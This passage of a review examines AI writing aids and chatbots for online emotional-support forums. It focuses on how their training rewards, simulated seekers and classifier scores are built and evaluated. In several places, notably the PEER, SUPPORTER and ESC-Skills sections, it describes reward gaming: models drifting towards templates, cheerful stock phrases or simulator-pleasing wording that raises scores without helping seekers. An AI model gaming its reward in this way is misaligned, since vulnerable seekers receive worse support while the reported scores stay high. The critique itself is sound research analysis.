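Forum members have already judged millions of comments by voting on them, so using their votes as training data takes little extra work. Kim and colleagues used votes to train LLUMI, which has a generator that writes whole comments and an improvement model that revises a supporter's draft. They collected more than 310,000 pairs of posts and comments from r/SuicideWatch. Both models are versions of Mistral 7B, an open model small enough for a community to run on its own machines.

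The generator's training had three stages:

1. **Imitation.** The model learned to reproduce 42,503 comments, up to three per post, each with at least two more upvotes than downvotes.
2. **Votes.** It then learned from 4,390 pairs of a better and a worse comment. Some pairs set a comment from the top 2% by votes against one from the bottom 15% in the same thread, with a gap of at least 15 votes. Others set popular human comments against the model's own attempts and always counted the human comment as better.
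3. **Ratings.** Crowd workers rated 840 comments for readability, empathy, connection, practical guidance and safety. The researchers turned these ratings into another 675 pairs.

The second and third stages used direct preference optimization, which makes the better comment in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely.

Votes show what readers of a thread liked, and the seeker is at most one of those readers. A comment that harshly criticizes the seeker's boss could get many upvotes without making the job any easier. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that upvotes may reflect visibility, popularity or what feels good to bystanders. Pairs with the 15-vote gap also come only from busy threads, so the model got none from posts that hardly anyone noticed, where a single supporter's wording may matter most.

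Ratings are at least tied to a specific question, but they can also reward the wrong things. LLUMI's comments averaged 239 words after the second stage and 331 after the third, although it was prompted to give concise support. A program that scores formality from 0 to 1 gave them 0.98 and real comments 0.53.

The third stage seems to have improved the ratings less than the published percentages suggest. LLUMI's average rating for building a connection with the poster was 48% higher than that of real comments before this stage and 109% higher after it. But LLUMI's average rose only from 3.98 to 4.06 out of 5, while the average for real comments fell from 2.69 to 1.94, perhaps because the second test used different posts. GPT-5-nano, a small commercial model with no special training for this task, scored 3.97 in the second test.

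LLUMI was also tested on a benchmark of 100 counselling questions, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. It scored 4.74 out of 5 for overall quality, and GPT-4 scored 4.57. Llama 3.3, a much larger open model, scored 5.00, which suggests that the grading was rather lenient.

Researchers can also train a second model to predict what raters would prefer, and use its predictions as the reward. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *PEER* for a program that reasons in three steps before it replies to a seeker. Each attempt could earn 1 point for having all its parts, 1.5 points for correct reasoning and 0.5 points for a reply at least as good as a reference reply. An attempt could therefore earn 2.5 of the 3 points even if its reply, the only part meant for the seeker, was worse than the reference. Wang and colleagues warn that maximising a reward pushes replies towards repetitive templates, so they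 reduced the reward for replies that were too similar to each other or to earlier messages.

### Training on the seeker's next emotion

Rewarding a program for how the seeker feels next seems closer to the purpose of a support tool. This is difficult to do with old conversations because they contain the seeker's replies only to what the human supporter wrote, not to the program's new wording.

*Facilitating Multi-turn Emotional Support Conversation with Positive Emotion Elicitation* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a chatbot called SUPPORTER, trained on 1,053 support conversations. A classifier with 66% accuracy scored how positive each message was. One of the rewards used in training was higher when the chatbot's reply was more positive than the seeker's messages up to that point. This encourages cheerful replies, whether or not they make the seeker feel better.

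Another reward compared the chatbot's reply with the seeker's next message in the data, and was higher when the two were closer in positivity. If the seeker had written "I feel a bit better", a reply that was about equally positive received the highest reward. The seeker had been answering someone else, so the reward did not measure whether the chatbot's reply would have made the seeker feel better.

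Stock phrases score well on this kind of measure. An older chatbot came second to SUPPORTER on the main measure of eliciting positive emotion, and Zhou and colleagues found that it often used lines such as "I am glad I could help you". But when three crowd workers acted out 100 difficult situations in conversation, they judged SUPPORTER more supportive than a standard chatbot 59% of the time and less supportive 34% of the time.

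Newer systems make up for the missing answers by having a language model play the seeker. *RLVER* (2025) describes a medium-sized model that was trained on a simulated user's emotion scores and matched leading commercial models on a test of emotional conversation.

*ESC-Skills* (Zhu, Dou and colleagues, 2026) used simulated seekers to improve a chatbot's written instructions without retraining the model. The researchers first had the language model Claude Opus label how each supporter message in about 1,100 conversations seemed to change the seeker's state. Claude then used these labels to write 27 guides to situations such as grief or resistance to help. The researchers tested the guides on 500 simulated seekers and had Claude revise the ones that did badly.

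The final 34 guides raised the average emotion score that the model Qwen3.6-Plus achieved with 100 other simulated seekers from 66.4 to 72.1, and the number of successful conversations from 13 to 31. However, the researchers used the same simulation method to develop and test the guides, so the guides may partly teach a chatbot how to raise that simulator's scores. Each new or revised guide also had up to three attempts to raise the average score of 15 difficult seekers, and the researchers kept the best attempt. Some guides may therefore have passed by luck, just as the highest of 30 forecasts can be too high.

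The original conversations also contained few examples of harm. Claude found 9,697 messages followed by a clear improvement in the seeker's state and only 484 followed by a clear decline, even though Zhu and colleagues had added 196 failed conversations.

### Which emotion should the tool aim for?

All of these rewards treat a more positive seeker as a better result. *Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement* (Kim, Mok and colleagues, 2025) shows why this can go wrong. A sentiment classifier gave a positivity score of 0.758 to a perfunctory "Thank you" and only 0.583 to a message in which a seeker admitted that things would not be easy but showed real willingness to change. A tool that maximised positivity would therefore favour wording that gets the polite thanks.

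In the invented example above, the full rewrite's 0.61 could be a 0.48 chance of gratitude plus a 0.13 chance of relief, and the light edit's 0.52 could be 0.30 for gratitude plus 0.22 for relief. If the designer targeted only relief, the light edit would beat the full rewrite at every weight, even with the same forecasts.

A designer can also describe the target emotion with numbers. In *From Notepad AI to Social Media*, Hasan, Soumik and Shahid (2026) propose using three scales: valence (how pleasant an emotion is), arousal (how intense it is) and dominance (how much in control the person feels). Relief and excitement are both pleasant, but relief is calmer. Their example is a prompt for a language model to raise valence, lower arousal and leave dominance unchanged. For someone who feels trapped in a job, a designer might want to raise dominance too.

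Hasan and colleagues use the same scales to measure how much a rewrite changes a text's emotion. A classifier gives the original and the rewrite each an emotion label, and each label becomes a point in the three-dimensional space. Their Emotion Drift Index is the average squared distance between the two points. They tested it by having a language model rewrite 15,294 comments from a toxic-comment dataset in four styles. The "inspirational" style had the highest index, 1.82, and changed the emotion label of 76% of the comments. It changed the label from angry to happy for 8,814 of the 10,240 angry comments.

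The index would make a bad goal for a support tool. It measures the emotion in the text, not the reader's reaction. It also doesn't distinguish between directions of change, so making a happy comment angry scores as highly as making an angry comment happy. A program could even get an excellent score by replacing an angry comment with an unrelated happy one. Hasan and colleagues say the rewrites preserved the comments' meaning, but they did not measure this.

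Kim, Mok and colleagues suggest targeting values instead of emotions. They rewarded a chatbot when simulated seekers went on to express values such as benevolence or self-direction. Afterwards, the seekers' estimated distress averaged 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.86 for a version trained to produce positive emotion. This is weak evidence that targeting values works better, because the distress estimates correlated with real people's ratings at only 0.345. In addition, a simulated conversation could end as soon as the seeker expressed thanks with a positivity score of at least 0.6, a threshold that even a perfunctory "Thank you" would have met.

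### Do LLUMI's rewrites keep the supporter's voice?

LLUMI's improvement model starts from a human draft, so it is closer to a peer supporter's writing tool than the chatbots are. To train it, Kim and colleagues randomly picked comments from r/SuicideWatch posts with more than ten comments and had GPT-5-nano rewrite them. They told it to make each comment warmer and more supportive, keep it concise, make it sound like a real Reddit user, and not mention crisis hotlines. They then trained Mistral 7B to produce the same rewrites from the post, the original comment and a few rewritten comments from similar posts.

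The improvement model learned what GPT-5-nano considers a supportive comment. They don't mention using votes to train it, although the generator learned partly from what the community liked.

For the evaluation, crowd workers chose whether they preferred an original comment or its rewrite by either LLUMI or GPT-5-nano. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that the rewrite was consistent with the original's content and with its voice or style.

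| | Rewrite preferred | Content match | Style match | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 182 of 213 (85.4%) | 3.10 | 2.71 | 103 words |
| LLUMI | 173 of 211 (82.0%) | 2.89 | 2.67 | 112 words |

The raters preferred the rewrite in 83.7% of the 424 comparisons. The published averages for the rewrites are 3.03 for content and 2.75 for style, but these seem to cover only the comparisons that the rewrite won. The averages for all 424 are about 3.00 and 2.69. The midpoint of the scale is 3, so the raters were neutral about whether the content matched and leaned towards saying that the style did not.

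Kim and colleagues conclude that LLUMI preserves the original meaning, intent and style about as well as GPT-5-nano does. The comparison is fair, but both models could be equally poor at keeping a supporter's voice. The original comments averaged 33 words, and even if LLUMI had kept every word, about 70% of a typical rewrite would have been new.

The researchers' own check of 2,000 comments and their rewrites also suggests that the rewrites replace much of what the supporter said, though they don't often say the opposite. The researchers report high semantic similarity, but the average cosine similarity was 0.244. Added material could explain part of this, since a long rewrite can contain the whole draft and still be mostly about other things. But a rewrite that contains the whole draft should logically imply it, and a classifier gave this an average probability of only 0.23. The classifier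 rated contradictions less likely, at 0.16 or below in either direction of comparison.

In terms of the invented example, LLUMI behaves like a tool with a low w. That may suit a supporter who has no idea what to write, but it is a poor fit for someone who has been through the same thing and found their own way of saying so.

The raters were again bystanders, so their preference does not show that the rewrites would have helped the seekers. They had not written the drafts, so they could only guess what the supporters intended. They also judged a few examples in a survey, where a long, thoughtful comment takes little effort to read. Ten comments of LLUMI's average length would give a seeker more than 1,100 words to read, compared with about 330 for ten average drafts by the supporters.

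## How could such a tool be built into a platform or browser extension?

A tool that forecasts reactions and suggests rewrites needs access to the comment box. A platform can build the tool into its own site and apps, or members can install it as a browser extension. An extension is a small program that changes how web pages look and work for the person who installed it.

ConvoWizard is a browser extension that Chang, Schluger and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil tested in the debating forum r/changemyview (*Thread With Caution*, 2022). It forecasts whether a discussion will turn uncivil, not how someone in distress will feel, and it leaves all the rewording to the writer. But unlike HAILEY and PeerPen, it put a forecast of the next reply into the comment box of a live forum.

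### How ConvoWizard works

When a user clicks "reply", the extension copies the earlier comments in that conversation from the page's HTML and sends them to the researchers' server. There, a model called CRAFT, trained on comments that the forum's moderators removed for incivility, estimates the probability that the next comment will be uncivil. If the estimate is above 0.55, a "context" box warns that the conversation may be getting tense. The box's red background deepens as the estimate rises.

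A separate "reply" box deals with the draft. Every five seconds, the extension sends the unfinished text to the server, and CRAFT makes a new estimate with the draft added to the end of the conversation:

risk without the draft = CRAFT(earlier comments)

risk with the draft = CRAFT(earlier comments + draft)

If the draft raises the risk by more than a small margin, the reply box turns red. If the draft lowers the risk in a conversation that was already tense, the box turns green. In an invented example, a conversation starts with an estimated risk of 0.60. A draft that raised the estimate to 0.72 would turn the box red, and a rewording that lowered it to 0.50 would turn the box green. In calm conversations the box never turns green, because early testers found it confusing to read that they had reduced tension that wasn't there.

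The estimate made without the draft is about the user's own next comment, while the estimate made with the draft is about somebody's reply to it. This hardly matters in a debate, where incivility from either side is a bad sign. In a support thread, however, one estimate would describe the supporter's comment and the other the seeker's reaction, so the difference between them would mean little. A support tool should instead compare the forecasts for the draft and a rewrite. It would also need different training data, because no moderator would remove a comment like "Don't worry! I'm there for you", even though it may disappoint a seeker.

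The server also stored each version of the draft it received, even if the user then cancelled the reply. With one check every five seconds, it would store about 36 versions of a reply that took three minutes to write.

### Moderators, vetting and the trial

ConvoWizard needs no access to a user's Reddit account, so Chang and colleagues could have released it without asking anyone in the forum. They asked the moderators first because a wrong warning could affect people who had never installed the extension. The moderators agreed as a group and helped write a public announcement, which they pinned to the top of the forum. They also passed members' questions and concerns to the researchers.

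Chang and colleagues gave each participant a personal activation code. They turned away accounts with no established history in the forum, partly to keep out trolls who might try to trigger the strongest warning. They worded the warnings as information about "tension" rather than as instructions on what to post.

In the first phase, everyone had the full tool for 30 days, and 47 people finished. The second phase lasted 60 days, and 14 people finished. For each r/changemyview post a participant replied to, the extension randomly either showed its boxes or only recorded the drafts. The researchers then formed 334 pairs, each with one reply written with the boxes and one the same person wrote without them, in conversations with the same estimated risk.

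In tense conversations, average drafting time rose 9%, from 174.2 seconds without the boxes to 189.5 seconds with them. Chang and colleagues treat this as a response to the warnings because the increase in calm conversations was not statistically significant. But that increase was 7%, from 124.3 to 133.4 seconds, so these figures are weak evidence that the effect was specific to tense conversations.

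In tense conversations, estimated risk tended to rise during drafting when the boxes were hidden and to fall when they were visible, but both trends were very weak (the correlations between time and risk were 0.05 and −0.06). In calm conversations, risk fell either way, but the trend was weaker with the boxes (−0.06) than without them (−0.13), the opposite of what a designer would want. A few people also wrote most of these replies. If all the pairs came from the 14 who finished the second phase, each supplied about 24 on average, so one or two unusual writers could have shifted the results.

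Participants liked the tool more than one might expect from these numbers. Of the 35 first-phase users who remembered the reply box changing, 19 (54.3%) said it had stopped them from posting something they might have regretted. But of all 47 participants, 61.7% said the tool flagged harmless replies at least sometimes, and 34% said it missed harmful ones at least sometimes. One person stopped paying much attention to the reply box because its assessment changed so often.

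Chang and colleagues did not measure whether the replies received more civil answers. They name this as a question for later research.

### Prompts on large platforms

Platforms can test a prompt on far more people. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) describes a trial on Twitter with 219,052 users who had not opted in. In one group, users who wrote a reply that a program identified as offensive saw a prompt asking them to reconsider it. That group posted 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the group without prompts. After seeing a prompt, people sent 69% of the tweets as they were, revised 22% and cancelled 9%. The effect faded as the same people saw more prompts.

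*Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2024) tested a newer Reddit feature with 97,616 people in 33 communities. Moderators write rules, and the site checks each post against them as the user types. In r/AskReddit, for example, a title has to end with a question mark. If a draft breaks a rule, the site shows the user a message and can block the post.

People with the feature submitted 13% fewer posts, but between 5% and 6% more of their posts stayed up. Reddit's automatic moderation program also removed 35% fewer of their contributions. This is a good result for a busy moderator, but it would be harder to defend in a support community, where a cancelled comment may leave a seeker with no answer. The nervous supporters the tool is supposed to help are probably the most likely to cancel.

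The Twitter program evaluated the text of a reply, and the Reddit feature checks text against rules. Neither prompt includes a prediction of how the recipient will react.

### Showing people emotions instead of risk

In *Emotionally Aware Moderation*, Su, Zierau and colleagues (2025) tested a dashboard that shows the emotions in a text. Participants read an anti-abortion comment by a user called Eva and drafted a response. Some could then press a button to see percentages for anger, fear, sadness, surprise and happiness in Eva's comment. Others saw percentages for the same five emotions in their own draft, and a control group saw no percentages. Both versions of the dashboard also offered advice on wording.

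A classifier found less hate speech in responses from people who had seen Eva's emotions than in the control group's. Their responses also scored slightly higher for anger and fear and clearly higher for sadness, although these differences could be due to chance. Su and colleagues analyzed responses from 103 of the 161 people they recruited, excluding the 58 who could not correctly recall what feedback, if any, they had received. Those who remained had paid the most attention to the dashboard, and ordinary users would probably notice it less.

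People who saw scores for their own drafts were more critical. Seven of the 36 called the scores inaccurate, and one wrote, "it really just feels like I'm being censored." Nobody who saw Eva's emotions reported feeling censored.

The groups were small, but the result suggests a gentler starting point for a support tool. Before the supporter writes anything, the tool could point out that the seeker seems frightened as well as angry. This might improve the draft without predicting the seeker's reaction or rating the supporter's kindness.

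### Writing for the score

One ConvoWizard user said of its warnings, "I kept rewording my reply until it stopped showing up orange." The user added that the reworded replies were usually less effective and, looking back, "too wishy-washy to change anyone's view". Another participant avoided the word "you" because the program seemed to react to it, whether or not the message was confrontational. Avoiding "you" would make it hard to write supportive messages such as "I'm there for you".

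Something similar happened in the other trials. In Su and colleagues' trial, one participant's draft mentioned rape as a situation in which abortion is necessary. Deleting the word "rape" lowered the draft's fear score, although the participant had not been afraid. Katsaros and colleagues labelled 100 of the revised tweets and found that 18% of the edits only masked swear words.

Among Reddit users who submitted something, moderators removed posts 17.7% more often from those who had the new feature. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that some users changed their posts just enough to get past the rules. The comparison is not entirely fair because the feature had already discouraged some people from posting, and those who went ahead may have been more determined to break the rules.

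Rewording a draft until the colour changes is like having a program search 30 candidates for the one with the best forecast. Both are likely to produce wording that the model misjudges. The fall in estimated risk during ConvoWizard's trial is therefore weak evidence that the replies improved, because participants could see the colour and the same model produced both the colour and the risk estimates. A better test would score the finished replies with a different model whose output the writers never saw. It would be better still to examine the responses those replies received.

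Supporters who write for the score could remove the most useful part of a comment. Suppose a supporter drafts "I had a job like that and it nearly broke me", and the box turns red. Deleting the second half might turn it green. But the seeker learns much less from "I had a job like that", and the deleted words may have been the only ones in the thread that showed somebody understood.

If the tool checked drafts only when supporters asked, they would have fewer chances to learn the model's quirks. They also wouldn't have to watch a box change colour while trying to comfort someone.

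### A platform feature or an extension?

| | Platform feature | Browser extension |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The platform can switch it on for everyone, and can also ask seekers | Each supporter chooses to install it, but seekers may never know |
| Reach | All members, including those on phones | Members who install it, mostly on computers |
| Moderators' say | As much as the platform allows | None, unless the makers ask |
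| Who can see drafts | The platform and any outside company that runs the model | The makers and any outside company that runs the model |
| Who can change the target | The platform, or moderators if it lets them | The makers, or the supporter if there is a setting |

An extension makes the supporter's consent clearer than a built-in platform tool would, because the supporter has to install it, but it doesn't secure the consent of the other people in the conversation. ConvoWizard also sent their comments to its server, and most of them had presumably not signed up, though the pinned announcement gave them a chance to find out. In r/depression, those comments could include a stranger's account of a personal crisis. A platform could ask seekers when they post whether they mind supporters using such a tool, which an extension has no good way to do.

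A tool built into a platform can reach more people than a browser extension. ConvoWizard worked only in Chrome and only with Reddit's old desktop design, and one participant used it less for that reason. Extensions that read a page's HTML can also stop working when the site changes its layout. But outside researchers can build an extension without the platform's help, whereas the Twitter and Reddit trials each had authors who worked for the company.

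A platform feature can give moderators more control than an extension usually does, if the platform allows it. The 33 communities in the Reddit trial chose to take part, and each wrote between 2 and 32 rules. Their members had no choice, because the trial enrolled anyone who began a post on the current desktop site. The feature could only search for words and patterns, but Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a trained model could handle rules such as "Be kind".

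Wikipedia already has a related feature, Revise Tone, which shows new editors passages that may not sound like an encyclopedia and encourages them to consider changing the tone. Wikimedia Phabricator, the public task tracker for Wikipedia's software, lists it as available to everyone on the Arabic, English, French and Portuguese Wikipedias since a trial ended in July 2026. New editors completed these tasks 38.7% more often than ordinary copy-editing tasks, and the quality of their edits did not fall. The feature aims for neutral prose, which is a very different goal from comforting someone. But each Wikipedia's community can configure it, and a support platform could let each forum do the same.

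Moderators would probably insist on making the final decisions themselves. In *Mind Your Ps and Qs*, Lambert, Mok and colleagues (2025) built a Chrome extension that helps Reddit moderators find and reward good contributions. They left every final decision to the moderators because earlier research had found that moderators want to keep that power when they use automated tools.

Control over the target emotion matters because the target is hard to see from outside. A platform could switch it from relief to excitement, or to the number of replies per thread, and the suggestions would still appear in the same box in the same friendly style. At a minimum, the target should be public, and changing it should require the moderators' agreement.

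### Where the model runs

Developers also have to decide which computer will process the drafts. The most private choice is the supporter's own phone or laptop. Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving social media for democratic discourse*, propose optional writing aids that would suggest kinder wording before a user posts. The aids would run on the user's device where possible to keep drafts private. They have not tested this proposal.

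Running the model on a device limits its size. A model with 7 billion parameters, like those behind LLUMI, takes up about 14 gigabytes at the common precision of 16 bits per parameter. Compressing it to 4 bits reduces this to about 3.5 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality. A good laptop can handle that, but a cheap phone would probably struggle. The combined tool would also have to run the model several times per comment. Developers would find it harder to discover where the tool goes wrong, because they would never see any drafts.

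If the community ran its own server, it could use a larger model without sending drafts to an outside company. Moderators could test one version of the model and know that every supporter was using it. But volunteers would have to pay for the server and keep it secure. They might also be able to read drafts that people decided not to post, and in a small community they may know the writer. Such drafts can reveal more than the supporter would say in public, so the server should delete every draft as soon as it has processed it.

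A commercial cloud service offers the strongest models, and the community needs no equipment of its own. But the tool must send the seeker's post and the supporter's draft to a company whose terms determine how long it keeps them and whether it may use them commercially. The company can also replace the model, in which case the same draft might get a different forecast and the community would have to repeat its tests.

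These options can be combined. A small forecaster on the device could check drafts privately, and the tool could contact a server only when the supporter asked for a rewrite. For a reply that takes three minutes to write, the tool would then send one version of the draft instead of about 36. It would still have to send the seeker's post too, because a rewrite that ignored the post would offer only generic reassurance.

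### What the supporter sees

An opt-in tool tends to attract people who already care about their wording. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a study of civility may be unusually thoughtful about it. Turning a tool on for everyone reaches the others, but it also interrupts people whose wording was already fine. Developers faced this problem with Tone Check, which prompts Wikipedia editors to revise promotional language. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, they planned their trial without a limit on prompts per editing session and intended to learn from it whether they needed one.

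For a support community, a reasonable compromise is to show everyone a button and do nothing until they press it, much as HAILEY does. Supporters who are stuck could find help easily, and nobody would receive a warning they had not asked for. However, someone confidently writing "Just get over it" will probably not press the button.

The tool could respond with a warning, ready-made text or something in between. A warning alone frustrated some ConvoWizard users. One complained of having to rethink a whole statement without learning why the new version was better, and 14 of the 47 wanted more concrete suggestions for reducing tension. Cheng and colleagues propose ready-made text, shown in a preview that the user can accept with one tap. This is convenient, but it makes accepting the program's words easier than finding one's own, and LLUMI's rewrites show that the new text may keep very little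 of a supporter's comment.

A hint would leave more of the writing to the supporter, so the message would probably still sound like them. For the draft "Don't worry! I'm there for you", the hint might be, "This could sound as if you want them to stop worrying. Could you mention the job?" A supporter who was still stuck could then ask for a full rewrite.

Explanations were also the most popular request in the ConvoWizard survey. Participants could choose up to three improvements that mattered most, and 23 of the 47 picked explanations of why the program had found something tense. In the emotion study, 10 of the 28 people who saw Eva's scores had trouble interpreting them or wanted to know how the program had calculated them. The plan for Wikipedia's tone feature, posted on Wikimedia Phabricator, is to highlight the sentence in question and offer guidance on rewriting it instead of showing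 only a score.

A drawback of highlighting is that it shows people exactly which word to delete. An explanation written by a language model may also sound convincing without being the real reason for the forecast. But an explanation is still more useful than a colour, because the supporter can disagree with it. For example, a supporter who has talked to a seeker for months may know that the seeker hates sympathy and likes blunt advice. That supporter can safely ignore a warning that the draft may seem blunt, but a red box wouldn't show them why the draft was flagged.

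The tool should also show when its predictions are uncertain. Under Wikimedia's *machine assistance* guidelines, designers should explain important limits and not hide uncertainty that affects a decision. If the tool forecasts 52% relief for the rewrite and 50% for the draft, the difference is too small to justify changing the draft.

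## Do supporters write better replies, and do recipients benefit?

Many supporters feel for the person they are answering but fail to show it, which is the best argument for helping them with the wording. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, asked 968 people in the United States to comfort a language model that played someone in trouble, such as a person who had lost a job or a parent. Afterwards, 87% of them said they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but a language model that scored the conversations rated only 9% as having done so effectively. The scoring may have been harsh, but that wouldn't explain why people's self-ratings were almost unrelated to the scoring model's ratings. How empathic people thought they were in general also barely predicted how they wrote.

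If that is right, a suggested phrase can help a supporter express concern they already feel. The help takes seconds, and the supporter still decides what to post. It might also encourage some members who read posts but never answer to start replying. People who tried PeerPen told Kim and colleagues that it made replying less work and made them more confident about offering support. A slightly formulaic reply is probably better for a seeker than no reply.

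### The HAILEY trial

The main early test of this argument is the HAILEY trial. Between April and September 2021, Sharma and colleagues invited TalkLife members who had just replied to someone. The study site randomly assigned those who clicked the invitation to write with or without HAILEY. The final groups had 139 and 161 people. The researchers discarded data from anyone who quit early, so the results exclude people HAILEY may have annoyed into leaving.

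Both groups first received a short empathy training with definitions and examples. Each person then answered ten real posts from TalkLife's archive, with instructions to write "a supportive, empathic response". The whole session took about 21 minutes on average.

Sharma and colleagues used a classifier to score the empathy expressed in each reply from 0 to 6. They also asked 50 other TalkLife members to judge which reply was more empathic in 1,390 pairs, each with one reply from each group to the same post.

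| Supporters | Mean score with HAILEY | Mean score without | Rise | Raters preferred assisted reply | Raters preferred unassisted reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.77 | 1.48 | 19.6% | 46.9% | 37.4% |
| Found replying hard | 1.74 | 1.25 | 38.9% | 49.1% | 36.0% |
| Did not find it hard | 1.79 | 1.60 | 11.9% | 44.6% | 41.5% |

HAILEY seems to have made the replies a little better. The 19.6% rise is only 0.29 points on a six-point scale, and both averages are below 2. Raters called 15.7% of the pairs equal and preferred the assisted reply in about 56% of the rest, where 50% would mean no difference.

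The result for people who found replying hard is more impressive, because HAILEY brought them almost level with everyone else. However, the researchers asked about difficulty after the writing, and HAILEY may have changed the answers. Someone who usually struggles may have said the writing was easy because they got good suggestions, which would put them in the other group. Experience is a safer way to divide people, because the researchers asked about it at the start, and this comparison also suggests that HAILEY helps most the supporters who need it most. Scores rose 33.7% among people who had never done online peer support and 12.5% among those who had.

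Few people relied heavily on HAILEY. Of the 116 whose habits fitted a single pattern, 26 never asked for help, and only three always asked and always used what they got. The 26 averaged 1.13 for empathy, the lowest of any pattern, and Sharma and colleagues suggest that asking could have helped them. But the control group averaged 1.48 with no help. The people who never asked were probably putting in less effort, so most of the gap between them and the other patterns is weak evidence of the tool's effect.

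Some people ignored the suggestions for good reasons. One complained that HAILEY's wording kept implying they had "been through the same thing" as the seeker. For the post about the stressful job, HAILEY could suggest adding "I know how difficult things can be at work", which would be untrue if the supporter had never had a job.

Another 30 people tried a version that showed an empathy score on request but didn't suggest wording. The classifier's scores and the human ratings differed on whether this version helped, and users found the score harder to act on than suggested wording. Because the sample was small, this is only slight evidence that supporters need more than a score.

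### The scoring program had also trained the tool

The classifier that scored replies in the trial also supplied the main reward when Sharma and colleagues trained PARTNER. When a supporter clicked "Replace", the reply's score was therefore likely to rise whether or not the reply had become more comforting. For example, if the classifier scored questions too highly, HAILEY's extra questions would have counted as an improvement.

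In earlier work, the score correlated with whether seekers "liked" a comment and whether they formed a relationship with the supporter. But people wrote those comments themselves, without help from a program trained to raise the score.

The human comparison deserves more weight because the raters had no part in training the tool. They agreed that the assisted replies were better, by a modest margin. They also came from TalkLife and may have sought support there, which makes them better judges than ordinary crowd workers. The margin is a little less certain than the statistics suggest, because the researchers chose the size of the trial as if every reply were independent, but ten replies by one person tend to resemble each other.

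None of the raters had written the posts. The trial ran on a separate site, so the replies never reached the people seeking support, some of whom had posted up to nine years earlier. Sharma and colleagues avoided asking support seekers for their views for safety reasons, but call for research on how seekers perceive such replies.

They also removed posts about suicide and self-harm, so the results cannot be applied to a forum like r/SuicideWatch. One post got through the filter because its author had spelled "cut" with spaces between the letters. Supporters flagged 2.9% of the 1,939 sets of suggestions they requested, mostly for being irrelevant. One suggestion, "It's a bad face", was unlikely to comfort a recipient.

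### MepsBot and a study of ten students

Two smaller studies had similar aims. In *Exploring the Effects of Technological Writing Assistance for Support Providers* (2020), Peng, Guo and colleagues tested MepsBot, a writing assistant, on 30 students who all had at least moderate symptoms of depression on a standard questionnaire. Each student commented on three posts in a mock-up of a depression forum, and MepsBot appeared when they first clicked "Preview".

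For half of the students, MepsBot rated how much information and emotional support each student's draft offered and suggested an improvement, such as using more positive words. The other half saw real r/depression comments that resembled their draft and were rated highly by MepsBot's classifiers.

On a seven-point scale, average confidence that the comment offered emotional support rose from 4.33 for the first draft to 5.11 for the final version, and confidence that it offered information rose from 4.42 to 5.11. The study had no group without MepsBot, so some of the increase could come from rereading the draft.

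Students who saw ratings revised their comments in 16 of 45 tasks, compared with 36 of 45 for those who saw examples, but confidence rose by similar amounts in both groups. Several students submitted their first draft unchanged because MepsBot had given it high ratings, and one said a high score would make a comment feel reliable. The ratings came from classifiers that matched human labels only 64% to 68% of the time, so some of that reassurance was probably undeserved.

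MepsBot's classifiers also judged the results, rating 66 of the 90 first drafts and 79 of the final versions high for emotional support. This measure has the same weakness as HAILEY's score, since one student described adding the positive keywords that MepsBot had suggested.

In *Exploring the Effects of AI-assisted Emotional Support Processes*, Shin, Park and colleagues (2022) built a Korean forum app that gave supporters more structure. A program predicted the emotion in a post and offered the supporter three opening phrases to choose from. The app then prompted the supporter to describe the poster's situation in their own words and ask a question. Ten students each wrote two comments with this help and two without it, and half the students started without it.

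A university counsellor rated the comments for empathy without seeing which version had produced them. The assisted comments averaged 4.55 out of 5 and the others 3.25. The difference is large, but it is based on one person's ratings of 20 comments of each kind. A university counsellor, possibly the same one, had also written the opening phrases.

One of the students worried that every comment would end up sympathising with sadness, and said that in hard times they sometimes wanted to meet "a lively person". Some HAILEY users said that a seeker may want practical help more than empathy. A tool that raises every comment's empathy score could still leave the seeker with very similar comments.

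Supporters in all of these studies were generally positive about the tools. In the HAILEY group, 70% felt more confident about giving support afterwards, and 78% wanted a tool like it on TalkLife or similar platforms. Confidence matters if it gets hesitant people to reply, but it is weak evidence of better replies, because Kumar and colleagues found that people are poor judges of their own empathic writing.

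### Could coaching replace live rewriting?

HAILEY's effect looks smaller than the combined effect of everything else in its trial. The replies that these posts had originally received on TalkLife averaged 1.11 on the classifier's scale, and the control group's replies averaged 1.48. That gap of 0.37 points is larger than the 0.29 points that HAILEY added. The control group had just been trained, but they had also volunteered for a study and could see an instruction to be empathic, so the training can't explain the whole gap. Still, supporters seem able to improve a good deal without a program in the comment box.

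The experiment by Kumar and colleagues tested coaching directly. Each of the 968 participants had three four-minute conversations with the language model. After each of the first two, an AI coach gave one group about 120 words of feedback on what they had written, and they could ask it questions. Another group watched two short videos by a communication expert, a third got both, and a control group got neither. The coach mostly told people to acknowledge the other person's feelings and to stop giving unsolicited advice.

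A language model scored the conversations on six habits, such as asking for more of the story or dismissing emotions. The coach raised the overall score by 0.98 standard deviations, the videos by 0.55, and the combination by 1.26. The two videos last 92 seconds in total, so a platform could get more than half of the coach's effect by asking new members to watch them.

Improvement varied a lot between participants. Only 21.6% of the coached participants improved by more than the normal fluctuation in their scores could explain, compared with 2.9% of the control group. GPT-4o also did both the coaching and the scoring, using the same list of good and bad habits. As with HAILEY, a higher score therefore partly shows that people did what the program rewards.

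To check the scores, Kumar and colleagues had 150 other people compare pairs of conversations and pick the one that would make someone feel more heard. The raters chose the higher-scoring conversation 51% of the time when the scores differed by one point and 73% of the time when they differed by five. The coach raised scores by an average of 2.9 points. Kumar and colleagues say people would prefer the coached conversation about two-thirds of the time with that difference, but the statistical model they fitted to the choices implies about 58%. That is close to the 56% for HAILEY, although the two comparisons are too different to show which method works better.

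Coaching has the clear advantage of preserving the supporter's own voice. Participants used one of the coach's full example phrases in only 1.3% of conversations after coaching alone, and their messages stayed nearly as varied as the control group's. Messages from four language models playing the supporter were much more alike than people's. Coaching also doesn't need real seekers, since people can practise on an invented job loss without sending a stranger's post to a server.

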